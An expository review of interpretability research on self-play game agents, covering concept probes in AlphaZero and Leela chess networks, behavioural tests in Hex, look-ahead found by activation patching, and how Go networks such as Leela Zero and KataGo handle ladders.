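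Concepts can also become weaker deeper in the network. In the Leela networks that Hammersborg and Strümke probed, early blocks represented pawn concepts, such as two pawns of one colour on the same file, more strongly than later blocks.

A probe can only find concepts that researchers have thought to test, so McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the activations into recurring patterns that add together, without using labels. Some of the patterns matched human ideas about chess, but most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. This and the levelling-off at block 10 suggest that the list of human concepts covers the first half of the network much better than the second. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) later extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters.

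### A world champion reads the games

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the study's authors, assessed AlphaZero's progress from its games alone, before seeing the other results. The games pitted versions saved at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps against each other, with 100 games between each consecutive pair.

| Later version | Earlier version | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost |
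|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 16,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 64,000 | 32,000 | 79 | 20 | 1 |
| 128,000 | 64,000 | 52 | 20 | 8 |

The published results in the last row add up to only 80 games, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

Kramnik judged that the 16,000-step version valued the pieces only crudely. It misjudged material in complicated positions, made bad exchanges and lost because it ended up with too few pieces. The 32,000-step version valued material well and exploited these mistakes.

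Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main change he saw was in king safety when the two sides had different kinds of pieces. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks, including long-term sacrifices of material, and overestimated its own. He also thought the later version was somewhat stronger in every respect.

King safety was again a difference in the games between the 64,000-step and 128,000-step versions. The 128,000-step version was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted material its opponent sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra pieces. Kramnik saw less difference between the two versions in quiet positional play and in endgames.

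His account supports the order found by the regression, with material first and king safety later. This agreement is valuable because he did not rely on Stockfish's formulas, as the probes and the regression on broad concepts do. However, his account is one reader's opinion of a single training run, and a strong player may notice failed attacks more readily than slow improvements in pawn play.

### Openings in training and in history

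Opening moves give another way to compare AlphaZero's development with that of human players. White has 20 legal first moves, and the untrained network gives each roughly the same probability. Its preferences change little for the first 25,000 training steps. It then adopts the two most popular human first moves, e4 and d4, which advance the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, within about 30,000 steps. The rise of e4 takes about 10,000 steps, or one per cent of the run.

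Black's replies change in the same period. The four most common human replies to e4 are pawn moves to c5, c6, e5 and e6. Together they start with 20 per cent of the probability, an equal share for four of 20 possible moves, and reach 80 per cent by about 60,000 training steps. If Black plays e5, White can plausibly move a pawn to d4 or a knight to f3. Both moves gain probability quickly, but the network soon drops the pawn move and settles on the knight move, which is also the standard human choice.

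McGrath and colleagues propose that the network could recognise good openings once it had learned the right concepts, particularly material and mobility. The timing is consistent with this, because the network has largely learned material by 30,000 steps and the weight on mobility is growing as the openings spread. But better search results could have improved the network's concepts and its opening moves at the same time, so the timing doesn't establish that one caused the other.

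The researchers also measured how varied the first moves were, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$. AlphaZero starts with an entropy of $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits, which corresponds to twenty equally likely moves. After a million steps, the entropy averages 2.86 bits across the training runs, which corresponds to about seven equally likely moves.

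Human players' first moves became more varied over time, whereas AlphaZero began with every option and narrowed them down. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, almost everyone played e4, so the entropy of the first move is only 0.33 bits, about the same as for a split of 94 per cent for one move and 6 per cent for another. Players later took up d4 and then more flexible first moves, such as advancing the c-pawn or developing a knight, and the entropy in top-level play had reached 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century.

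The human and AlphaZero figures are not directly comparable. McGrath and colleagues note that the human records come from relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner. Nobody recorded the games in which people first found out that some opening moves are bad. The human figures also describe the habits of many players, whereas AlphaZero's are the move probabilities of individual networks. The researchers warn against reading much into AlphaZero's clear preference for d4 late in training, because its training games are quick and contain added randomness.

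Separate training runs can also produce networks that play different openings. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most heavily analysed openings, both sides advance their king's pawns and bring out a knight, and White then moves a bishop to b5. Black's main replies are moving a knight to f6, the Berlin Defence, and moving a pawn to a6. Players considered the Berlin slightly worse for many years, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level. Many now consider the two replies equally good. The table gives the probability of each reply in four fully trained networks that differ only in their random starting point.

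| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Two of the networks strongly prefer the Berlin and the other two strongly prefer the pawn move, which supports the human view that neither reply is clearly better. The training loop probably amplifies small early differences into these strong preferences, because the search spends more visits on moves that the network already favours, and the network then learns to imitate the search.

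The order in which the broad concepts gained weight varied less between training runs than the choice of opening did. The averages over three runs had margins of error narrow enough to separate early concepts from late ones. Self-play seems to lead reliably to the idea that material matters, but not to a particular opening.

### The same concepts in other chess agents

Hammersborg and Strümke trained their own self-play agents on small boards, which need far less computing power. One agent played on a 4 by 5 board and the other on a 6 by 6 board. No archive of human games exists for these variants, so they took their test positions from games between different checkpoints, with added noise. For each of four concepts, they collected 250,000 positions where the concept was present and 250,000 where it was absent.

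On the 4-by-5 board, the agent trained for 100 rounds of 250 games each. Probes first detected a signal for having more material, then one for being able to capture the enemy queen at about 30 rounds, and one for an available checkmate at about 50. The 6-by-6 agent tells us less about the order, because the probes could already detect material and mate threats in its untrained network. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and to connections that carry the input past each block.

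The 4-by-5 agent never clearly represented whether it was in check. It still drew almost all its games, and Hammersborg and Strümke confirmed by searching the full tree of possible moves that a draw is the correct result on that board. They had expected check to be important because it rules out most other moves, and they suspect it matters less on a board with so few moves to choose from. The 6-by-6 agent did learn the concept. Evidently, an agent can play a small game almost perfectly without easily readable knowledge of a concept that human players consider basic.

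Hammersborg and Strümke's later study of Leela networks, on the full board, found a different order again. Check was the first concept to become strongly represented, followed quickly by threats to either side's queen. Their labels and training stages do not exactly match AlphaZero's, so the two timelines cannot be compared step by step. Across the studies, concepts with an immediate effect on the game, such as check, material and an attacked queen, tend to appear early.

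Research from 2025 and 2026 has moved on to newer Leela networks, which are transformers, so each square can use information from every other square within a single layer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each layer of one such network into its policy head to see which move would rank highest at that depth. In one puzzle, captures ranked highest in the early layers and checks by layer 9. At layer 12 a quiet rook move ranked first, and only the final output gave the correct knight sacrifice.

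Sandmann and colleagues also played the layers against each other and rated them on the Elo scale of playing strength. The rating rose from 351 for the input to 993 at layer 5, barely changed until about layer 10, then jumped from 1117 at layer 11 to 2268 for the full network of 15 layers. The late jump fits one of the explanations for the flat second half of AlphaZero's plots, that the later blocks turn concepts into a choice of move. The late layers also increasingly favoured safe concepts over aggressive ones.

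Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reversed the order of a probing study. They first broke a Leela network's computations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any time, and then looked for a chess rule that described each feature. They tested each rule by its precision, the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and its recall, the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

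One feature marked enemy pieces that a pawn could capture, with a precision of 97.0 per cent and a recall of 86.6 per cent. Another marked squares where the enemy queen threatened mate in one, with a precision of 67.0 per cent and a recall of 10.0 per cent, so it missed most of these squares. Lin and colleagues explain such low figures by feature splitting, in which the network divides one human concept among several narrower features. A linear probe can hide this splitting because it adds up many activations, so several narrow features may look like a single concept.

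## Whether the networks use the concepts they hold

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. To find out whether it does, researchers need a behavioural test or an intervention. In a behavioural test, they give the agent positions that it loses unless it acts on the concept. In an intervention, they alter the activations that seem to carry the concept and check whether the network's move probabilities change.

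An agent can pass a behavioural test without using the concept being tested, for instance because its search happens to try the right reply. Intervening on the network shows more directly what the agent's choice of move depends on, but the experimenter first has to guess where to intervene.

### Behavioural tests in Hex

Lovering and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests in their 2022 study of Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on six-sided cells. Black wins by linking the top edge to the bottom, and White by linking the left edge to the right. Stones are never moved or captured, and a draw is impossible. The study used an agent that Andy Jones had trained with AlphaZero's method to play on a 9-by-9 board. Its network has eight layers, and its search examines 64 positions per move. When it moved first, it won 92 per cent of its games against MoHex, which plays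 perfectly on boards of this size.

The simplest concept in the study is the bridge:

```
    X
  a   b
    X
```

The two X stones don't touch each other, but each of them touches both a and b. If the opponent takes a, X takes b and joins the stones, and if the opponent takes b, X takes a. A player who knows the pattern can treat the stones as connected and spend moves elsewhere. Lovering and colleagues tested nine concepts from guides for Hex players:

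- The bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span are patterns in the middle of the board whose stones the opponent cannot separate.
- An edge template is a stone that the opponent cannot cut off from the edge.
- A ladder is a chase across the board. In a bottleneck the defender holds the attacker off, and in an escape a stone already in the ladder's path lets the attacker through.
- A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player already, because that player can make any enemy stone there useless.

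For the probes, the researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept. They placed the pattern at different points on an empty board and added random enemy stones. Boards without the concept had similar numbers of stones, but the pattern's own stones were scattered. Each concept had a short-term version, in which further stones connected the pattern to the edges of the board so that using it was enough to win, and a long-term version, in which the pattern stood alone. The probes' selectivity was high for the short-term versions and slightly lower for the long-term ones.

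The behavioural tests used another 100 boards per concept. In the test for the bridge, Black has a chain from top to bottom with a bridge as its only gap, and White has stones leading up to the gap from both sides. White plays into the bridge, and Black must take the other cell or lose. Dead and captured cells needed a different test, because the agent should leave them alone. In this test, the agent played the game out against itself and failed if it ever filled one of these cells.

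By the end of training, the agent could use all seven of the other concepts to win. Lovering and colleagues compared when each score first rose 5 per cent above its starting level, and scores on the behavioural tests generally did so earlier in training than probe scores. The two ladder concepts were an exception, since probes could easily detect them from early on. The agent also passed the tests earlier in training with search than with the policy head alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the agent first discovers the concepts through search, and that the network learns them later by learning to imitate the search.

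The early successes may not have required any concept, however. In the bridge test, the right reply completes Black's chain and ends the game, so the search can find it by trying moves until one wins. The policy head's later success without search is better evidence that the network itself recognises the pattern. The network also had to learn which cells touch each other, because its design does not specify this. Its weights began to reflect the layout only about halfway through training, after the agent's play had started to improve. The search does not need this knowledge because it can apply the rules of the game to check whether a chain is complete.

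The short-term versions were easiest to read from the final layers, and the long-term versions from the middle ones. The same was true of networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The network needs information from the whole board to recognise that a pattern wins at once, and may need more layers to gather it. A pattern that decides the next move may also belong close to the output that selects the move.

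Even at the end of training, the agent wasted moves on useless cells in 25 per cent of the tests for them. It may still have recognised them, because the loss function rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one endgame where most moves had a forecast above 0.98, the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 games. An agent can therefore fail a behavioural test because the concept makes no difference to the result. For this reason, a wrong reply loses the game in the tests for the other seven concepts.

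In all seven of those tests the opponent is about to complete a chain, so a general skill at interrupting chains might be enough to pass several. Lovering and colleagues also did not alter the network's activations. Their results show that the agent holds the concepts and plays as if it used them, but not that its moves depend on the information the probes found.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

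Chess players calculate several moves ahead. They might work out, for example, that if they give up a knight, a pawn has to take it, and then a rook gives checkmate. Tree search does this explicitly, one position at a time. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a chess network does something similar internally, in a single evaluation without search.

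Jenner and colleagues studied a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero transformer. It had learned to match the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network, and did not generate its own training games. They then trained it further so that it could work from the current position without the preceding ones. In every layer, the network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can test what it stores at a particular square.

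Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess and kept 22,500 that the network solved and a much smaller one did not, because a position that a weak network can solve may need only rules of thumb. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers call these the first, second and third moves.

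Their main intervention was activation patching, which has four steps:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
2. Run it on an altered copy of the position, with one pawn added or removed or one piece moved.
3. Run it on the original position again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have fallen.

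The researchers chose alterations that made the right move bad in the main network's evaluation but barely changed the small network's output. Detecting the difference between the two positions should therefore require look-ahead rather than simple rules of thumb.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. As a control, the researchers patched every other square except the altered one and the first move's destination. The largest effect among these squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent. In the example, the choice of the knight move thus depends heavily on what the network stores at h4, which the rook will not reach until White's next turn.

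Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information travels. Components called attention heads pass information between squares, and each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

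Jenner and colleagues also found heads that follow the way pieces move: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads in the network. When they blocked the information that the heads for the relevant piece carried away from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. However, the network's input already marks which squares a piece could reach from each square, so the network did not have to learn piece movement from scratch.

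A probe supported the results of the interventions by identifying the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in one type of position. The puzzles were difficult and forcing, so the result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in quiet positions. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply was to the same square as the first move, usually capturing a sacrificed piece. In the rest, the effects were weaker, and setting the single weight to zero mattered less than setting the other 4,095 to zero.

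In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) repeated the experiments with the same network on longer puzzles. Patching the fifth move's destination also affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles, and probes predicted the seventh move's destination slightly better than chance. The head in layer 12 mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other lines.

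Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line of play at a time. Cruz therefore collected 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. This suggests that the network uses the later consequences of both first moves to choose between them.

Probes could read where the opponent's replies would land, but Cruz found no significant direct effect from patching those squares. The network may still use the information indirectly. Jenner and colleagues suggest that hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the first move look worse, so patching might miss the reply's role. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

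### Solutions that the last layers override

A network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues read a ranking of moves from each layer of this same Leela network. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of them, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68 per cent.

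Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. Patching the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. They conclude that the network calculates the solution but a learned preference for safe play then overrides it.

The evidence that look-ahead produced the intermediate solution is good for only some of the puzzles. In 2,068 puzzles, patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Setting the single weight in layer 12 to zero removed the right move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when the researchers set all the head's other weights to zero. They regard 29.9 per cent as a lower bound because the information can take other routes. But some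 of the right moves may have ranked first because they were checks or captures, which earlier layers tend to favour. The value head also does not rate most of these positions as wins. On average, it gives the side to move a 22 per cent chance of winning, which rises to 76 per cent after the right move is played.

To test the idea of a preference for safety, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's formulas, as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero. They measured how much a layer's favoured moves would change each concept:

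$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.75 and improves the player's king safety by 20 points, and the only other move has a probability of 0.25 and worsens it by 40. The layer's preference for king safety is then $0.75 \times 20 - 0.25 \times 40 = 5$. By this measure, the late layers' shift towards safety was an increase in the weight they gave to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

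Sandmann and colleagues then calculated which change in the activations would most reduce this preference, and added it during the network's evaluation. The best setting reduced the influence of the opponent's threats just before the last layer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved, raising the success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. It also solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles with an overridden solution. Fifty random changes of the same size helped much less on average.

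The experiment shows that caution makes the network miss correct solutions. It doesn't show that the network contains anything like Stockfish's concept of a threat, because the researchers derived the change from its effect on the choice of moves, not from activations they had first identified as representing threats. With the change, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than uncover hidden solutions. Almost any push towards aggression may help, since the winning move in such puzzles is often a sacrifice.

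Training on these puzzles would discourage the override. The policy head learns to match the visits of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the right move. They suspect that such positions hardly ever arose in training, so the network applies a preference for safety that usually works to positions where it does not. They found overridden solutions in other Leela networks too, but ran the interventions on only one.

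### One decision, feature by feature

Lin and colleagues studied a single choice in more detail, using a newer Leela transformer called BT4 that also learned from self-play guided by tree search. For each part of every layer, they used a sparse, simplified copy that imitates the part's output with 16,384 features, 30 of them active on any square. They matched features from these copies to chess rules and removed them one at a time to see how the move probabilities and the later features changed.

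In their main example, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A white bishop on d3 supports the queen, and Black's rook cannot defend h7 because a knight stands in the way. BT4 finds 99.6 per cent of checkmates in one move without any search, but here it gives the winning move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and slightly prefers a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues made several changes to find out why:

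| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the signal that the bishop covers h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the strength of the bishop features | 0.7% |
| Add a false signal that Black's rook covers h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% |
| Remove only the feature that marks the g2 pawn | 90.6% |

The false rook signal is the most informative of these changes for human concepts. It lowered the network's probability for the queen move, which a human player would also reject if the rook defended the pawn. Doubling the subtraction of the bishop features is less convincing, because it goes beyond removing a signal and adds its opposite, which may never occur in play.

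The g2 pawn has no role in the checkmate, yet removing its feature had almost the same effect as taking the pawn off the board. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's position seem secure, so the network overvalues defence and misses the win. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the feature matters, since the changes they made to test it moved the relevant probabilities by less than four percentage points.

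Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two top-rated moves across many positions. The two sets shared about 13 features on average, or 7 per cent of the combined set. The overlap was below 2 per cent when the network rated one move much higher than the other. These results fit Cruz's finding that the network processes alternative lines partly in parallel.

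The method depends on how closely the simplified copies match the original network. The copies reproduce more than 60 per cent of the variation in each part's output, so they may miss some of the computation. The detailed account is also based mainly on one position in one network. That position is unusual because BT4 rarely misses a checkmate in one move.

### Which ideas have causal support

Calculation has the strongest causal support of any human chess idea tested so far. Well-controlled interventions changed the network's choice of move in thousands of puzzles, although only in sharp positions. There is also direct evidence for the idea that one piece defends or supports another. When Lin and colleagues altered a signal for it, the move probabilities changed as a chess player would expect. That result needs repeating in many more positions.

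King safety and threats are harder to classify. Steering shows that a preference for safe moves affects what Leela plays, but nobody has located a representation of king safety in the network and shown that Leela's moves depend on it. Probes and play both provide good evidence for the bridge and the other Hex patterns, but no intervention has shown that the play depends on what the probes detect.

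The evidence that chess networks use material balance, mobility, space and the bishop pair still comes from probes and from McGrath and colleagues' regression, which shows that some of these concepts are correlated with a good forecast but not that they cause it. It would be surprising if a network this strong ignored material. But all the interventions on chess networks described here used Leela, so they did not test the concepts in AlphaZero, where researchers had tracked their development.

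## What Go networks learn, and what they learn late

The earliest evidence about Go ideas in a self-play agent came from its games rather than its activations. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how AlphaGo Zero's play changed during a three-day training run of 4.9 million games. After 3 hours it was mainly trying to capture stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of life and death, territory and influence (the effect of stones on distant parts of the board). A game from hour 70 contained several battles at once and ended in a half-point win. The early focus on captures resembles AlphaZero's progress in chess, where it learned about material before king safety.

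Human beginners learn the ladder, a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture the other's stones, among their first tactics. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only "much later in training" than the other ideas. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not give the hour.

These judgements are weaker evidence than the probing results for chess because AlphaGo Zero's developers, including the professional player Fan Hui, based them on the games rather than on probes of the network.

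### Corner sequences that came and went

Joseki are standard sequences of moves in a corner that professionals regard as fair to both sides. AlphaGo Zero's developers recorded when each of five human joseki, including one called the small avalanche, first appeared in its self-play and how often the program played it.

A sequence's first appearance is weak evidence that AlphaGo Zero rated the moves highly, and frequent use is better evidence. The program chose the first 30 moves of each training game at random, in proportion to the search's visits, so a short sequence could appear by chance over millions of games.

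After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's most frequent corner sequence was weak. By 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from both edges. Professionals often play it too, but AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and preferred it. By the end of training, it favoured several variants that professionals had not known.

A joseki depends on the judgement that neither side has a better move along the way. When AlphaGo Zero stopped playing one, it had probably found an improvement rather than forgotten the sequence. Joseki are therefore more like chess openings than like the concept of material, because an agent can learn the human version through self-play and later replace it.

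Agreement with professionals' moves also stopped growing early. In *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), the network's preferred move matched the professional's about 46 per cent of the time after 125,000 of 1.5 million training updates. The rate then levelled off, although the program kept getting stronger.

AlphaGo Zero's developers compared its network with one of the same design trained on human games. The self-play network predicted fewer of professionals' moves (49.0 per cent against 54.3 per cent), but it predicted the results of their games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

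### A ladder, move by move

The diagram shows a ladder on a small board of 7 by 7 lines. X is Black, O is White, and Black moves first.

```
     Start                        After 14 moves
     a  b  c  d  e  f  g          a  b  c  d  e  f  g
 7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .      7   .  .  .  .  .  X  .
 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .      6   .  .  .  .  X  O  O
 5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .      5   .  .  .  X  O  O  X
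 4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .      4   .  .  X  O  O  X  .
 3   .  X  O  .  .  .  .      3   .  X  O  O  X  .  .
 2   .  .  X  X  .  .  .      2   .  .  X  X  .  .  .
 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .      1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

White's stone on c3 has two liberties, c4 and d3. Black plays c4. This is an atari, a move that leaves an enemy group with one liberty and threatens to capture it. White can save the stone only by extending to d3, which gives the group two liberties again, d4 and e3.

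Black now plays e3, and White has to extend to d4. Black must choose the correct liberty each time. If Black played d4 instead of e3, White would extend to e3 and have three liberties, too many for Black to give atari on the next move. With correct play, the pattern repeats up the diagonal until White reaches the edge at g6. That extension leaves White with only one liberty, at g7, and Black plays there to capture eight stones.

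Suppose a White stone had stood on f6 from the start. The first nine moves are the same, but White's extension to f5 now connects with that stone, and the group has three liberties, at g5, g6 and f7. White has escaped, and Black's stones have many weaknesses. For example, a White move at c5 would put the stones on c4 and d5 in atari at the same time. Players call such a stone on f6 a ladder breaker.

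On a full-size board, the same chase from c3 to the opposite corner takes 63 moves and captures 32 stones. A single White stone near the far corner can make the chase fail disastrously for Black. People can work this out because White never has a real choice, so they follow the diagonal by eye and check whether anything is in the way. Facebook AI notes that human Go players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead.

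To read a ladder, a network has to connect the stones being chased to a possible ladder breaker at the other end of the diagonal, across points that are still empty. In the networks of AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero, information travels at most two points in each direction per block, so a breaker 14 points away can't affect the evaluation of the first move until about the seventh block.

Search doesn't remove the difficulty. Each pass adds one position to the tree, so reading the full-length ladder to its end takes more than 60 passes down the same line. If the network's forecast is wrong partway down, the search may stop exploring the line before reaching the end.

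### Mistakes that survived training

Tian and colleagues measured how well ELF OpenGo played ladders throughout its training. They collected 100 games with ladders from an online server where an earlier version of the program had played, took the decisive position from each, and added rotated and mirrored copies. They counted how often each checkpoint chose a wrong move.

The program's ladder play generally improved while the size of the training updates stayed fixed, got worse when the researchers reduced that size, and then recovered. The program still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 passes per move reduced the number of mistakes but did not eliminate them. The test positions were deliberately difficult, so the program probably handled ordinary ladders better than these results suggest.

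Despite this weakness, the earlier version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. It used about 80,000 passes per move. In some games its forecast suddenly dropped, partly because of ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, which process the board through small local windows, are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. Players who tested Leela Zero reported behaviour that fits this. In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a discussion on a Go forum, one player noticed that the program placed stones on the path of a ladder as if to break it, but the stones did not work. Another blamed the network's limited range, since the network was still shallow.

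Limited range can't explain the mistakes of larger networks, because 20 blocks are more than enough to carry information across the board. Yet in *How LZ reads out ladders*, a test on a single position, a 20-block version of Leela Zero needed search to judge a ladder that a 40-block version seemed to recognise at once. A player in the *Leela Zero progress thread* reports that even the 40-block networks sometimes lose games because of ladders. More blocks seem to help, perhaps because they add steps of computation as well as range.

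The training games may be part of the problem too. A player in *Leela Zero Stuck* suggested "mutual blindness", in which neither side can predict whether a ladder works, so neither plays it out and the training games never include the result. Stronger players also produce few examples, because the side that would lose the ladder predicts this and gives up the stones early. Played-out ladders can therefore stay rare in the training games even as the network improves.

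### How Leela Zero detects a breaker

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, examined how a 40-block Leela Zero network judges ladders without search. Each of its blocks outputs 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point of the board. Du built 50 pairs of positions that were identical except that one contained a ladder breaker. On average, the network gave the move that continued the ladder a probability of 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one. (These are averages on a logarithmic scale.)

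To locate the difference, Du used activation patching, the method that Jenner and colleagues later applied to chess. Du ran the network on the position without a breaker but replaced one channel's values in the first five blocks with those from the position with a breaker. Replacing channel 118's values produced 79.9 per cent of the breaker's full effect on the logarithm of the move's probability, enough to lower the probability from 39.7 per cent to about 5.6 per cent. The next most influential channel produced 15.7 per cent of the effect.

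This is good causal evidence that the network uses information about the breaker. That information also appears about as early as the network's limited range allows. Channel 118 apparently marks a stone that would break a ladder if there were one, but it does not represent the ladder itself. When Du moved one of Black's stones so that there was no ladder, the channel's activity hardly changed, although the network's move probabilities changed completely. Other parts of the network apparently combine the channel's information with the local position.

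The mechanism is also narrower than the human idea. A person who understands a ladder in one direction can understand it in the other three, but Leela Zero learned a separate mechanism for each direction. Du's collaborators found a similar breaker channel for each of the other three. The network was also less reliable when the ladder had already run further than in the test positions, which Du attributes to how rarely anyone plays a ladder out.

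Leela Zero learned something about ladders from self-play, since its inputs contain only the stones, recent positions and whose turn it is. It learned something closer to several detectors that work in common cases than to the rule a teacher would give a beginner.

### The answers KataGo receives

KataGo's network does not have to work out ladders from the stones. Before each evaluation, ordinary code reads them out and passes the results to the network. Wu lists the inputs that this code computes:

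- stones in groups with one, two or three liberties
- stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, in the current position and in each of the previous two
- points where a move would catch enemy stones in a ladder
- areas that stay safe even if the opponent plays any number of moves in a row

Without these inputs and the two shortcuts for ending games, KataGo was 161 Elo points weaker after the same amount of computing, equivalent to losing about 72 per cent of games against the full version. Wu removed all of these at once, so the result does not show how much the ladder inputs contributed. Players in the *Leela Zero progress thread* point out that DeepMind had also given ladder information to AlphaGo Master, the predecessor that AlphaGo Zero surpassed, but not to AlphaGo Zero.

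KataGo's code gives its network the outcome of ladders as an input, so it would be misleading to say that KataGo learned to read ladders by self-play. The network did learn what to do with that information, for example whether capturing the stones is worth more than a large move elsewhere. This is strategic knowledge that the code doesn't supply. But a probe that found the outcome of a ladder in KataGo's activations might only show that the network had kept this input. Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo for this reason.

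The same caution applies to liberty counts up to three, which KataGo receives as inputs. The network has to compute higher counts itself, and even with these inputs it misjudged cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed loop.

Even the right definition of a liberty count is uncertain. In a comment on Du's post, an expert player who had examined other Go networks argues that strong play depends on how many moves a capture would take. Capturing a group with two liberties may take three moves if the attacker must first make a protective connection. A network may compute something like this number instead of the literal count, and a probe for the literal count would then underestimate what the network has learned. The player also mentions positions where Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was down to its last liberty, which suggests that its counting relies on shortcuts.

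### Probing with the words of human teachers

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took its labels from human comments, because Go has no hand-written formula like Stockfish's that could supply them for influence or initiative. The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games until 2016. The 9,524 games on full-size boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

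Tomlin and colleagues chose the 30 most common Go terms in the comments. They trained linear probes to predict, from a network's activations for a position, whether the comment on that position contained a given term. They also tested 60 ordinary words as controls, along with four patterns that simple rules could find on the board: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls.

The study compared ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play, with a network that learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

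| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Alive | safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

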